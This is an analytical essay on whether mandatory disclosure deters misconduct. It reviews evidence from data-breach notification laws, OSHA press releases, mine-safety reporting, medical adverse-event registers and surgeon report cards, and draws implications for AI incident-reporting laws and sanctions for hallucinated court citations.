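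Murciano-Goroff collected data on the server software of 213,810 companies and compared those headquartered in California with those elsewhere, before and after the state enacted its notification law in 2002. The law made Californian companies' server software 1.8% to 2.8% newer. In one estimate, the difference was about ten days, on software typically more than a year and a half old. Among the 1,000 most visited websites, it was about a month.

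The comparison probably understates the law's effect, because companies outside California also had to notify Californian customers. It also covers only server software, which is one part of security. It is still the most direct evidence that a notification duty makes companies more careful, though Murciano-Goroff calls the impact modest. Larger firms responded more strongly. This fits the theory that reputation matters, since they have more customers to lose, but they also have more staff to install updates, which could explain the difference.

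Companies seem to respond more readily when the law gives them a way to avoid notification. Most notification laws exempt encrypted data, because a thief normally cannot read it. Miller and Tucker (2011), whose work Murciano-Goroff summarises, found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose laws contained this exemption. The hospitals were willing to pay to avoid sending notification letters, so the prospect of sending them must have had some deterrent effect.

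However, that pressure was to avoid triggering the notification requirement. Encryption does not prevent break-ins, but it limits the harm if the thief fails to get the key, and it exempts the breach from the law. Many exemptions did not address cases where the thief also got the key. Kesari found the largest fall in identity theft, 11%, in states that closed this gap. One possible reason is that some companies had encrypted just well enough to qualify for the exemption, and had to protect their keys once states closed the gap. California's legislators expected their encryption amendment to work through better security rather than more customer notices. Kesari measures thefts, not encryption, so this explanation remains a guess.

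The exemption for low-risk breaches may also influence precautions. It usually requires a company to investigate a breach and document its conclusion. Kesari suggests that companies able to investigate well also tend to have better security, and that the chance to avoid sending a notification letter gives them a reason to limit the harm in advance. A law that requires a letter regardless of risk removes that reason. The definition of a reportable incident in an AI incident law will therefore influence which precautions a developer takes. If only incidents that cause injury are reportable, a developer may invest in limiting injuries and neglect the malfunctions that could cause them.

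### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Vaaler and Greenwood find no fall in breaches, while Kesari finds a fall in identity theft. Both can be right if notices help people protect themselves after a breach. The estimates for identity theft are also statistically compatible. Vaaler and Greenwood estimate a 3% fall for 2005 to 2019, with a confidence interval from roughly an 8% fall to a 2% rise. That range includes the falls of 5.55% found by Kesari and 6.1% found by Romanosky and colleagues.

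The period studied also matters, since Romanosky and colleagues' data end in 2009, when most laws were new. By the time Kentucky passed its law in 2014, a company with customers across the country had been sending breach letters for a decade, and one more state's law made little difference to it. Kesari suggests that this is why the effect shrank for late adopters. If so, the first laws may have changed the behaviour of national companies everywhere at once, and the year term in the equation would have absorbed the change. Studies that compare states cannot detect a deterrent effect of that kind, however large.

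Two of the studies tested for such spillovers and found none. Romanosky and colleagues tested whether a law had less effect once many other states had one, and found no significant difference. Vaaler and Greenwood reasoned that smaller companies have mostly local customers and should respond to their own state's law, but they found no fall in breaches among companies outside the S&P 500 either. Their test is weak because many of these companies sell nationally.

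### Deterred companies or careful victims?

Victims protecting themselves could in principle account for the entire fall in identity theft, even if the laws did not deter companies. If companies are the source of 27% of identity theft, everyone whose data they lose gets a letter, and one recipient in five blocks the theft by freezing their credit, which stops anyone from opening new accounts in their name, then identity theft falls by 5.4% without any company changing its behavior. That is close to the fall Romanosky and colleagues found.

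One in five is roughly the rate seen in practice, since between 9% and 30% of people offered protection services after a breach accept them, according to the sources Kesari cites. When ChoicePoint, a data broker, lost the details of 163,000 people, fewer than 10% took its free credit monitoring. But the calculation also assumes that every breach leads to a letter and that every precaution works. Neither is true, so something else probably contributed, perhaps companies taking more care or banks cancelling stolen cards.

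Kesari estimates that a deadline for notifying victims and a requirement to notify credit agencies each reduce identity theft reports by about 8% to 9%. A deadline lets victims act sooner, but it should matter less to a company's reputation, which suffers much the same whether the letter goes out after 30 days or 60. Credit agencies can help consumers freeze their accounts but cannot punish the company that lost the data. Kesari concludes that the benefits come mainly from victims' own precautions and that reputational sanctions alone are unlikely to work.

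Notice to the attorney general is harder to classify. Attorneys general can warn the public, but they can also investigate and sue, so notifying them raises the expected sanction. A group of them obtained a $148 million settlement from the ride-hailing company Uber over a data breach. The estimated effect of notifying them is 9.58%, compared with 7.71% for notifying credit agencies. The difference might be the deterrent effect of involving someone who can punish, but without margins of error, it might equally be due to chance.

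The largest effect in Kesari's table, an 11% fall from the rule on encrypted data, does not fit the conclusion that the laws worked mainly because victims protected themselves. A notification letter helps when a thief takes both an encrypted file and its key, because the file is then as dangerous to the victim as an unencrypted one. But few breaches are likely to involve a stolen key, so better security at the companies seems a more natural explanation for the fall.

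A person who hears of a data breach can freeze their credit, but few people could do anything about a report that a developer had lost control of a model. If breach laws work mainly through victims, they are therefore weak evidence that reporting AI incidents to a state office will reduce incidents. They are better evidence for notifying people who can act on the information, as in the Alabama order.

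None of the state-level results bears on specific deterrence, because none of the studies followed individual companies after a first notice.

### Share prices

Investors' reactions give a rough measure of what disclosure costs a listed company, which is D in the concealment condition. Researchers compare the share price after an announcement with the price they would expect given how the whole market moved, and treat the gap as the cost.

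A company's share price usually falls only slightly and briefly after it discloses a breach. Acquisti and co-authors (2006), as reported by Romanosky and colleagues, found a fall of 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach. That is $60 million for a company worth $10 billion, but the fall did not last. Goel and Shawky also found that prices dip and then recover. Campbell and co-authors (2003) found a significant fall only when someone had gained access to confidential information. Ko and Dorantes (2006) followed breached companies for a year and found that they performed worse overall than other companies but that their sales grew faster, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving over the breach.

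Large individual cases look similar. In 2007, the retailer TJ Maxx disclosed a breach of more than 47 million customer records. It reported costs of $178 million, or less than $4 a record, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees and then attracted a takeover bid. Costs can be much larger, with estimates for the 2013 Target breach running from $248 million to $2.2 billion. But Vaaler and Greenwood point out that much of that went to banks and payment companies, which would have heard about the breach without any notification law.

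Companies' conduct can improve after disclosure even when share prices fall only slightly on average. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures. Hamilton (1995), cited by Romanosky and colleagues, found that the first publication reduced share prices by only 0.3% on average. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions the most.

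One likely difference is that emissions figures let anyone compare factories year after year, while breach notices are scattered and hard to compare. Vaaler and Greenwood found that only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions had a public archive of breaches by mid-2021. When they searched for a 2021 breach at Volkswagen and Audi's American business that exposed the data of more than three million people, several of the archives did not mention it, and Indiana's had a single line. They propose a national system that would grade companies' responses, much as the government publishes airlines' punctuality.

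Disclosure can reward people who know about a breach early, because they can bet that the share price will fall. Mitts and Talley (2019) found signs of informed trading before companies announced breaches, and Kesari notes that such trading could in effect subsidise breaches.

Every US state now has a breach notification law, so researchers can no longer compare current outcomes in states with and without one. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that require listed companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents, which lets them compare listed companies with private ones of similar size instead.

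### Notice fatigue

People who receive too many warnings may stop reading them. In an FTC survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. One reason may be that very few letters told readers which of their data had been exposed or whom to call.

Romanosky and colleagues found a significant fall in identity theft a year after adoption, but not at six or 18 months. They suspected that fatigue had weakened the laws, with customers taking more care for a while and then losing interest. The evidence for this is thin, because they estimated falls of 1.7% at six months, 3.1% at 12 and 2.4% at 18, and differences that small could easily be chance.

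Customers do seem to react to a new warning. Strahilevitz and Liu (2022), a working paper cited by Kesari, found that after a local breach was announced, people switched from cards to cash and put off some purchases in the short run. If customers react less to later notices, companies lose less business each time, so fatigue makes the notices less effective at deterring companies as well as at protecting customers.

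Fatigue could also explain why identity theft reports rise by about 5% where companies must disclose even low-risk breaches. People who get more letters about harmless breaches might be less likely to open one about a serious breach. Alternatively, the extra letters might prompt more victims to notice and report thefts, with no increase in the number of thefts. Kesari doubts the second explanation because companies also sent many letters under the baseline laws, and reports did not rise on average after those laws took effect.

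## Natural experiments: regulators who publicise violations

Breach letters both warn victims and embarrass companies, so comparing states could not show which effect had reduced identity theft. Workplace safety offers a cleaner test of publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release about any employer whose fine reached a set amount. Employers fined slightly less had usually committed similar violations but avoided the publicity.

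### A threshold at $40,000

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared employers whose fines fell on either side of the threshold for an OSHA press release, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in three. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. In an example from an earlier draft (Johnson, 2017), inspectors fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

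The method, called regression discontinuity, works only if chance determines which fines fall just above the threshold and which fall just below. OSHA never announced the threshold, so employers had no special reason to bargain a $41,000 fine down to $39,000, and Johnson found no cluster of fines just under it. He also found that in regions that had no such rule before 2009, a fine just over $40,000 made no difference to nearby employers.

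He mainly studied the neighbours, counting the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Neighbours of employers just above the line had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of employers just below it. But regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7, violations per inspection, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without a release.

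The effect shrank with distance, as the online appendix by Johnson shows.

| Workplaces in the same sector | Fewer violations per inspection | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The estimated 73% fall is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a 19% fall to a fall of more than 100%, which is impossible. The estimates for wider areas are smaller but rest on far more inspections. In the 2017 draft, workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance from the publicised workplace.

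Accidents also fell. In the same draft, a fine just above the line led to 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of several workers. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, because such accidents are rare and dividing by the share of extra press releases, as before, would again give an impossible fall of more than 100%.

### Where the 210 inspections come from

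The published abstract says OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson explained the arithmetic to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 km, and finds 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that one inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the next inspection of the same workplace. So

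311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194

The rounded inputs give a little less than 210, and in a later talk Johnson (2022) put the figure at more than 200. The number is therefore correct as reported, but it depends heavily on the chosen radius and the assumed effect of an inspection. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and found "at least 40" inspections. The earlier study put the effect of an inspection at between 28% and 48%, and using 28% would give 333.

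The calculation also assumes that an inspection without publicity deters only the employer inspected, although managers presumably talk to each other. In the other direction, it leaves out any improvement at workplaces that OSHA never visited, and OSHA and its state counterparts visit less than 1% of workplaces in a year. The figure is not a reason to replace inspections with press releases, since every release reported what an inspector had found.

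### Fear or instruction?

In Johnson's data, the neighbours of employers above the threshold had 0.4 to 0.7 fewer violations in every period up to three years. Each of these estimates is rough, but together they show no sign of fading, whereas the improvement should have faded within months if the releases had only reminded neighbours to check their equipment. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that he did not see a long-term effect and that too many other things influence safety. The comparison at the threshold largely answers his second point, because those other things should affect both sides equally.

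Learning is harder to rule out. If managers used the releases to find out which rules OSHA was enforcing, they should have fixed those problems first. The 2017 draft found a larger drop in violations of other rules, and Johnson concluded that this kind of learning was not the cause. In the published version, both fell by 0.22 violations per inspection. Violations of the publicised rules were less common to begin with, so this was a 25% drop for them and a 15% drop for the others, and some of the effect may well come from learning.

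The best evidence that publicity works by frightening employers, rather than by teaching them about safety, comes from differences in union strength. A press release cut violations within 10 km of the named employer by about 75% in counties with many unionised workplaces, but had no effect in counties with few. It also brought no improvement in states that weaken unions by letting workers in unionised workplaces avoid paying dues. A safety lesson is just as useful to a manager without a union, but workers who can bargain are better able to punish an employer for bad publicity. However, unions might also have spread the news, which would teach more managers as well as frighten them.

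Customers can also punish a named employer. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA issued a press release about it, and company lawyers told a former OSHA director that their clients worried more about a press release than a fine.

### Mine records that were already public

OSHA's releases told most readers something new. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, studied what happens when information that was already public reaches people who had not looked it up. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects US mines, had published its findings online since 2000, but few people visited the website, and it often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary.

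After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list their mines' serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. The companies also had to announce any imminent-danger order within four business days. Privately owned mines had no such duty, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, as in the breach studies.

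The working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) reports that citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with private mines. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, fell as well, so inspectors going easier on companies once a citation had consequences probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The injury count includes only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries causing at least a week's absence, which would be hard to hide.

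The improvement in safety came with a 7.1% fall in coal output per hour worked. The researchers assume that labour makes up about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so the extra cost was about 0.9% of revenue (7.1% of 12.5%). Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports the 0.9% as the fall in productivity, which understates the loss.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Before the law, an imminent danger order on the agency's website had no detectable effect on the owner's share price. Afterwards, a company's first announcement of such an order cut its share price by 2% on average over two days. Later announcements by the same company cut it by 0.55%, which fits the idea that repeated publicity affects the same offender less. Fear of investors may not be the whole explanation. Senior managers now had to certify the safety record every quarter, and may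 have started paying attention to it for that reason.

Most published court orders are like the old mine website in that anyone can find them but few people look. The Alabama order is more like the financial reports because it went directly to the people concerned.

### The offender already named

Johnson's evidence that publicity deters the named employers themselves is much weaker than his evidence that it deters their neighbours. Named employers had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections, against an average of 2.5. But publicity may provoke complaints, and so change which workplaces OSHA inspects. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, only 254 inspections remained, and the fall shrank to 0.64, which was far from statistically significant. Employers on both sides of the cutoff for publicity had also just been inspected and heavily fined, so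 publicity may have added little deterrence.

Publicity about individuals can make things worse. In *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, Prescott and Rockoff (2011) studied the effects of two kinds of law by using the different dates on which US states passed them. Registration laws give the police a released offender's address, and notification laws make that information public. Offences fell after registration, mainly those against people the offender was likely to know. Notification seemed to deter people who were not on a register but to increase reoffending among those who were. A likely reason is that publicly known offenders have trouble finding work, housing and friends, and so have less to lose from another conviction.

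Sanctioned lawyers face nothing like that exclusion, so the result does not apply to them directly. But it does support the theory's distinction between telling people who can watch the offender, such as police who have the offender's address, and telling everyone.

### What the successes had in common

OSHA's releases and the mine reports worked by reaching people who already dealt with the offender or resembled it. For OSHA that audience was local. Violations fell by about 50% where the main newspaper served few postal areas and 20% where it served many, and smaller papers were more likely to print the story. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson also described research in which regulatory violations rose after local newspapers closed. For mines the audience was investors, who could be anywhere. Lawyers fit this condition well because they have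 clients, a local bar and judges they will meet again. People who represent themselves do not fit it, and neither do AI developers that report incidents only to officials.

The audience must also be able to act on the information. Clients can leave a lawyer, but a business that has built its products on one company's frontier model may find switching expensive.

Both regulators publicised only serious violations. About 1% of OSHA inspections ended in a fine large enough for a press release, and three-quarters of the companies that owned mines never had to announce an imminent danger order. Judges who publish orders about invented cases have no agreed threshold for publication.

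The small number of announcements may have helped to keep each one noticeable. This condition is the least tested, because neither study varied the number of announcements, and the shrinking share-price reaction was to repeat announcements by one company. But it is also the condition that sanctions for hallucinated citations seem least likely to meet. OSHA's threshold limited its press releases, whereas any judge can publish an order whenever a lawyer files an invented case, so nobody can limit the number of orders if stigma weakens as more lawyers are named.

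OSHA's releases also came from an agency that might inspect the reader next. That threat has weakened. After the change of government in January 2017, OSHA issued no releases for about five weeks, and the first new one celebrated a safety partnership, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. OSHA's *News Releases* for August 2026 again include employers facing large fines, among them a brick manufacturer with $496,000 in proposed penalties. But inspections fell by 20% in 2025 and fines for severe violations by 42%, according to figures from six senators in Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). Johnson's threshold results come mainly from fines issued between 2009 and 2012, so they don't measure how much of the effect would remain with fewer inspections.

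AI incident laws are less likely to uncover violations than OSHA's inspections were, because the state depends on developers to report them. Court filings get closer scrutiny, since the opposing lawyer reads every brief and gains from finding a fake citation.

### Known hazards, known precautions

Workplace and mine safety have long-established, detailed rules. The press release about the Gainesville plant listed missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring, so any manager who read it knew what to fix. Critics can fairly object that publicity works in such fields because it only has to get people to take precautions they already understand, whereas much of the danger from AI is new and nobody is sure how to prevent it.

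The objection is weak for hallucinated citations, because looking up a case is simpler than rewiring a factory, and a lawyer who has heard of *Mata* knows both the hazard and the precaution. It is much stronger for developers of frontier models. The best reply is that violations of rules the releases never mentioned also fell, by 15%, so managers did more than copy one fix. Publicity may have made them more careful in general, and a more careful developer might find precautions that no regulator has written down. But a developer that does not know how to prevent a failure can respond to publicity by looking less hard for it, and a state that relies on the developer's own reports would have trouble noticing.

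## Incident registers: medical adverse-event reporting

American hospitals and medical device makers have had to report their own failures for decades, and auditors and researchers have counted the failures they did not report. Medicine therefore offers good evidence of how much a regulator misses when it relies on self-reporting.

### How a report travels

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, delivers far too much and the patient dies. The FDA will hear about it only if a nurse or doctor records the event and someone at the hospital suspects the pump rather than the person who programmed it. The hospital then has ten working days to report the death, the same deadline as for a serious injury.

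If a nurse notices the fault before it hurts anyone, the hospital may report it but does not have to, even if the same fault could kill the next patient. The manufacturer must report such malfunctions, but only those it hears about. FDA rules require it to assess every complaint about a device's quality, safety or performance, including spoken ones, and decide whether the event is reportable. It has the 30 days described earlier to report, or five working days in urgent cases.

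Most reports end up in MAUDE, the public device database. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, according to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in regulation, so MAUDE consists mostly of companies' accounts of their own products.

Hospitals also report to state systems, which cover all kinds of mistakes, not just faulty devices. Minnesota requires hospitals and surgical centres to report 29 types of often preventable event and to analyse the causes of each, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Reported adverse health events continued steady rise in Minnesota during 2023* (2024). These include surgery on the wrong part of the body, falls, and objects left inside patients. Pennsylvania's requirements are much broader. Since June 2004 its hospitals have had to report both "serious events" and "incidents", which can include events that could have hurt a patient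 but did not, according to *Reporting Requirements* by the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that collects the reports.

### Named and confidential registers

Minnesota publishes each hospital's adverse events under the hospital's name. In 2025 a local newspaper reported, in a story distributed by the newspaper group CNHI, that the Mayo Clinic's hospital in Mankato had reported 15 events in a year, including one surgical event and one potentially criminal one. Similar local coverage made OSHA's press releases effective, and a hospital manager who expects such coverage has a reason to prevent the next event.

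Pennsylvania keeps individual reports confidential but publishes statewide figures and lessons. The Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* describes its purpose as preventing harm from recurring, and each report as an opportunity to understand what happened. Hospitals are probably more willing to describe a near miss in detail when they do not expect press coverage.

Pennsylvania received 315,418 reports in 2024. Minnesota, with nearly half the population, received 624 in the year to October 2024, about a five-hundredth as many. Pennsylvania defines a reportable event much more broadly, so confidentiality can't account for the whole difference. A fair test would compare two states with the same definition, only one of which named its hospitals.

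The FDA has run public and confidential registers at the same time, and the confidential one had a serious drawback. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual public reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, and that over a million reports were held in a database only the FDA could access. The FDA argued that the arrangement made its reviews more efficient without sacrificing quality. But surgeons choosing devices could not see the reports, though they were among the people best placed to prevent further injuries.

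The FDA ended the programme in 2019, but summary reporting continued through exemptions that the agency never made public, according to a study in *The BMJ* covered by Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. Of the summary reports, 57% described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were wrongly recorded as covering only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

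The FDA is now making adverse-event reports easier to find. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven databases, including MAUDE, and publish reports in real time. The device data were due to move by the end of May, though The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that companies' reporting duties have not changed, but that patients' groups and lawyers looking for clients will find it easier to compare products.

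AEMS resembles the mine safety reform, in which Congress put already public records in front of investors. If publicity deters, manufacturers should make safer devices. They may also report fewer adverse events, because publicity makes disclosure more damaging and so strengthens the incentive to conceal. Either response would reduce the number of reports, so telling them apart requires an independent count of adverse events, which hospital records or insurance claims could supply.

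### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting is for drug reactions. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by monitoring patients in hospitals or general practices, and estimated that 94% went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article that cites their work, adds that under-reporting was similarly high in hospitals and community practices.

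Severe reactions also go unreported. Canadian researchers counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away, over six years, but the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Because the share reported varies so widely, multiplying reported drug reactions by a fixed number is not a sound way to estimate the true total.

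These reports usually come from doctors, nurses and pharmacists. When they don't report a drug reaction, it is probably because they are busy, don't recognise it, or assume the manufacturer already knows. Fear of blame can't be the main reason for a gap this large, because a reaction is often nobody's fault and a doctor who prescribed the right drug has little to lose by reporting one. The penalty for silence in the concealment condition would do little about the more probable causes, except perhaps by making hospitals assign someone to report.

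Hospitals' own mistakes are a closer comparison with AI misuse, because hospitals have more to hide. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programmes. It had reviewers read the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and then checked which of the harms they found had reached the hospital's own reporting system. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that 14% had. Its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that about half had.

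The rise from 14% to half is not clear evidence of improvement, because the first figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the second also counts other kinds of surveillance. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the two results as similar.

Hospitals report far fewer harmful events to outside authorities than they capture. In the recent study, hospitals captured 94 harmful events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare). If the events that hospitals missed were equally likely to be reportable, there were about 30 reportable events in all, and about 83% went unreported. These numbers are small, though. If the 15 are treated as a random sample, the true share of captured reportable events that hospitals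 report could be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

Hospitals did not have to report the other 79 captured events to anyone. A hospital can therefore fully comply with the law while the state learns of only a small minority of the harm. Whoever defines a reportable AI incident will face the same choice between a short list that leaves out most failures and a long one that few people follow.

Medical device makers sent the FDA 4.4 million adverse-event reports between September 2019 and December 2022, 13,587 of them about deaths, but many were late. *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a 2025 BMJ Group press release for another *BMJ* study, gives a headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. This is somewhat misleading because it includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late,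 two-thirds of them by more than five months. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, against 6.9% for low-risk ones. The researchers could not tell why, and a slow investigation of a complicated implant would look the same in the data as deliberate delay.

### Harm and reports of harm

The inspector general's two surveys of patient harm are a rare independent count, against which trends in reports can be judged.

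| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2010 | 2022 |
| Month studied | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Share of Medicare hospital patients harmed | 27% | 25% |
| Share of harm that hospitals captured, from the follow-up report | 14% (incident reporting systems only) | About half (incident reporting and other surveillance) |

The first two rows of findings come from HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Some writers give 13.5% for the first survey, as AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) does, because they leave out the less serious, temporary harms. On either measure, many patients were still being harmed. The fall from 27% to 25% over ten years could be sampling error, and even a real fall could have come from better infection control or some other change in American medicine.

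Reports are the product of two things:

R = H × c

If H is the number of harmful events and c is the share that somebody reports, hospitals record H × c events. For 1,000 patients, counting each harmed patient as one event, the first survey's figures give 270 × 0.14, or about 38 recorded events, and the second survey's give 250 × 0.5, or 125. The count more than triples while harm falls slightly. A researcher who had only the reports would conclude that hospitals had become three times as dangerous.

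Reports can fall while harm stays the same. A trend in reports shows deterrence only if the share of incidents reported stays constant, and a sanction that frightens people is likely to change that share.

Both state systems have recorded large increases. Minnesota's hospitals reported about 350 events a year before and during the early pandemic. According to FOX 9's *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events*, the number then rose to more than 500 in 2021, 572 in 2022 and 610 in 2023. It reached 624 in 2024. The state health department nevertheless says hospitals are getting safer.

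The Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024* says that Pennsylvania's director welcomed the 9.5% rise in reports that year and that she said healthy reporting goes with a culture that puts safety first. She may well be right. Serious events rose by 7.3% and those causing the greatest harm by only 1.1%. A stronger reporting culture would produce that pattern, since staff have some choice about recording a near miss but can hardly leave out a death. Minnesota's rise is harder to explain this way because its list includes only serious events.

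If officials welcome a rise in reports as openness and would presumably welcome a fall as safety, the count can't embarrass anyone or be used to test whether the register works. The Patient Safety Authority (2026) interprets its latest figures more cautiously. Reports rose another 3.6% in 2025, to 326,672, while the preliminary reporting rate fell, and the Authority warns that such changes may come from variation in reporting.

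Minnesota's next figures will be even harder to interpret because the state is moving to calendar years. The Minnesota Department of Health planned a single report covering 7 October 2024 to 31 December 2025. At the previous year's rate, that period would produce about 770 events. Comparing that total with the previous year's 624 would show a 23% increase, due entirely to the longer reporting period.

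### Surgeons with published death rates

Hospitals choose which incidents to enter in a register, but they can't easily omit deaths from a death rate. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on heart bypass surgery that gave patients' outcomes by hospital and surgeon. The hope was that patients would go to the better surgeons and the others would improve.

Report cards created a risk that surgeons would refuse the patients most likely to die. They adjust death rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment includes everything a surgeon can see at the bedside. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% chance of dying, and ten very sick ones, who each have a 20% chance. On average, 3.8 of them die. If the state's formula puts the risk for the sick patients at only 15%, the predicted number of deaths is 3.3, and the surgeon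 appears to be 15% worse than expected. If the surgeon turned those ten away, they would appear exactly average without getting any better at surgery.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects of heart surgery report cards using national Medicare data on patients at risk of surgery. The data included people who never had an operation, so hospitals could not improve the measured results by refusing patients. The study found that the report cards led providers to select patients. According to the University of Bristol's summary, *Is more information better?*, severely ill people had fewer bypass operations and more of the less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. Patients were also better matched with hospitals. Overall, though, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients,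 and concluded that the cards had reduced welfare "at least in the short run".

A hospital can drop its riskiest patients within weeks but may need years to retrain a surgical team, so a study that ends early will measure more of the harm than of the benefit.

Another difficulty is that patients and surgeons choose each other at the same time. If very ill patients read the cards and go elsewhere, a surgeon will see fewer of them without having turned anyone away. Studying a period when the state collects results but does not publish them would remove the patients' response to the cards, but it would also remove much of the surgeons' reason to avoid very ill patients, as the Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) points out. The blogger cites Dranove and colleagues and a 2012 paper by Chen and Meinecke, and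 concludes that report cards improve quality and affect the choice of patients, but only when the public can see them. This is more favourable to the cards than the conclusion of Dranove and colleagues, who found better matching but worse health overall.

On both readings, publication with names attached changed what surgeons did. No one has established as much for incident registers. But because surgeons could not hide a death, some avoided the operations in which deaths were likely, and people who needed those operations suffered. Courts face a milder version of this problem with hallucinated citations. A lawyer afraid of being named may check every case, as the judge wants, or may refuse to admit having used AI.

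### AI-enabled devices

Reports on AI-enabled devices go through the same channels. Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched MAUDE for them in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), the first systematic study of its kind. They matched 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to 823 FDA-cleared devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies bacteria and other microbes from patients' samples, and the other measures blood sugar through a phone app. They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, which seems inconsistent with their own breakdown, where the four largest product types add up to 82%.

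They avoid calling those two products dangerous. Nobody knows how often people use each device, so nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate, and the two companies may be more conscientious about reporting. Conversely, a system that relays patients' heart readings to hospital staff had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

The reports also leave out a lot, more so than for other devices.

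| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Some of what the form records is wrong. Companies classified two events involving the blood sugar monitor as deaths, although the text of both reports states that the device was not related to the death. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company filed it as an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues had expected confusion about who was responsible to cause under-reporting, but in this case it led to a report about a device that had worked.

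The main problem is that the FDA's form describes one event in one patient, so it has no way to record errors that show up only across many patients. More and better-completed forms would not solve this. Suppose an AI tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The tool is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because about 20 in 100 patients given that estimate by an accurate tool would not have the disease either. Only somebody who compares all 100 predictions with what happened will notice. The same applies to a tool that works less well for one ethnic group, or that a hospital in California uses on patients unlike those in New York on whom the company tested it. Such tools can also get worse as the patients change, without breaking at any particular moment.

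Doctors may ignore an AI tool they find useless, and that is not a reportable event. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. This duty would apply even if no one had noticed an injury.

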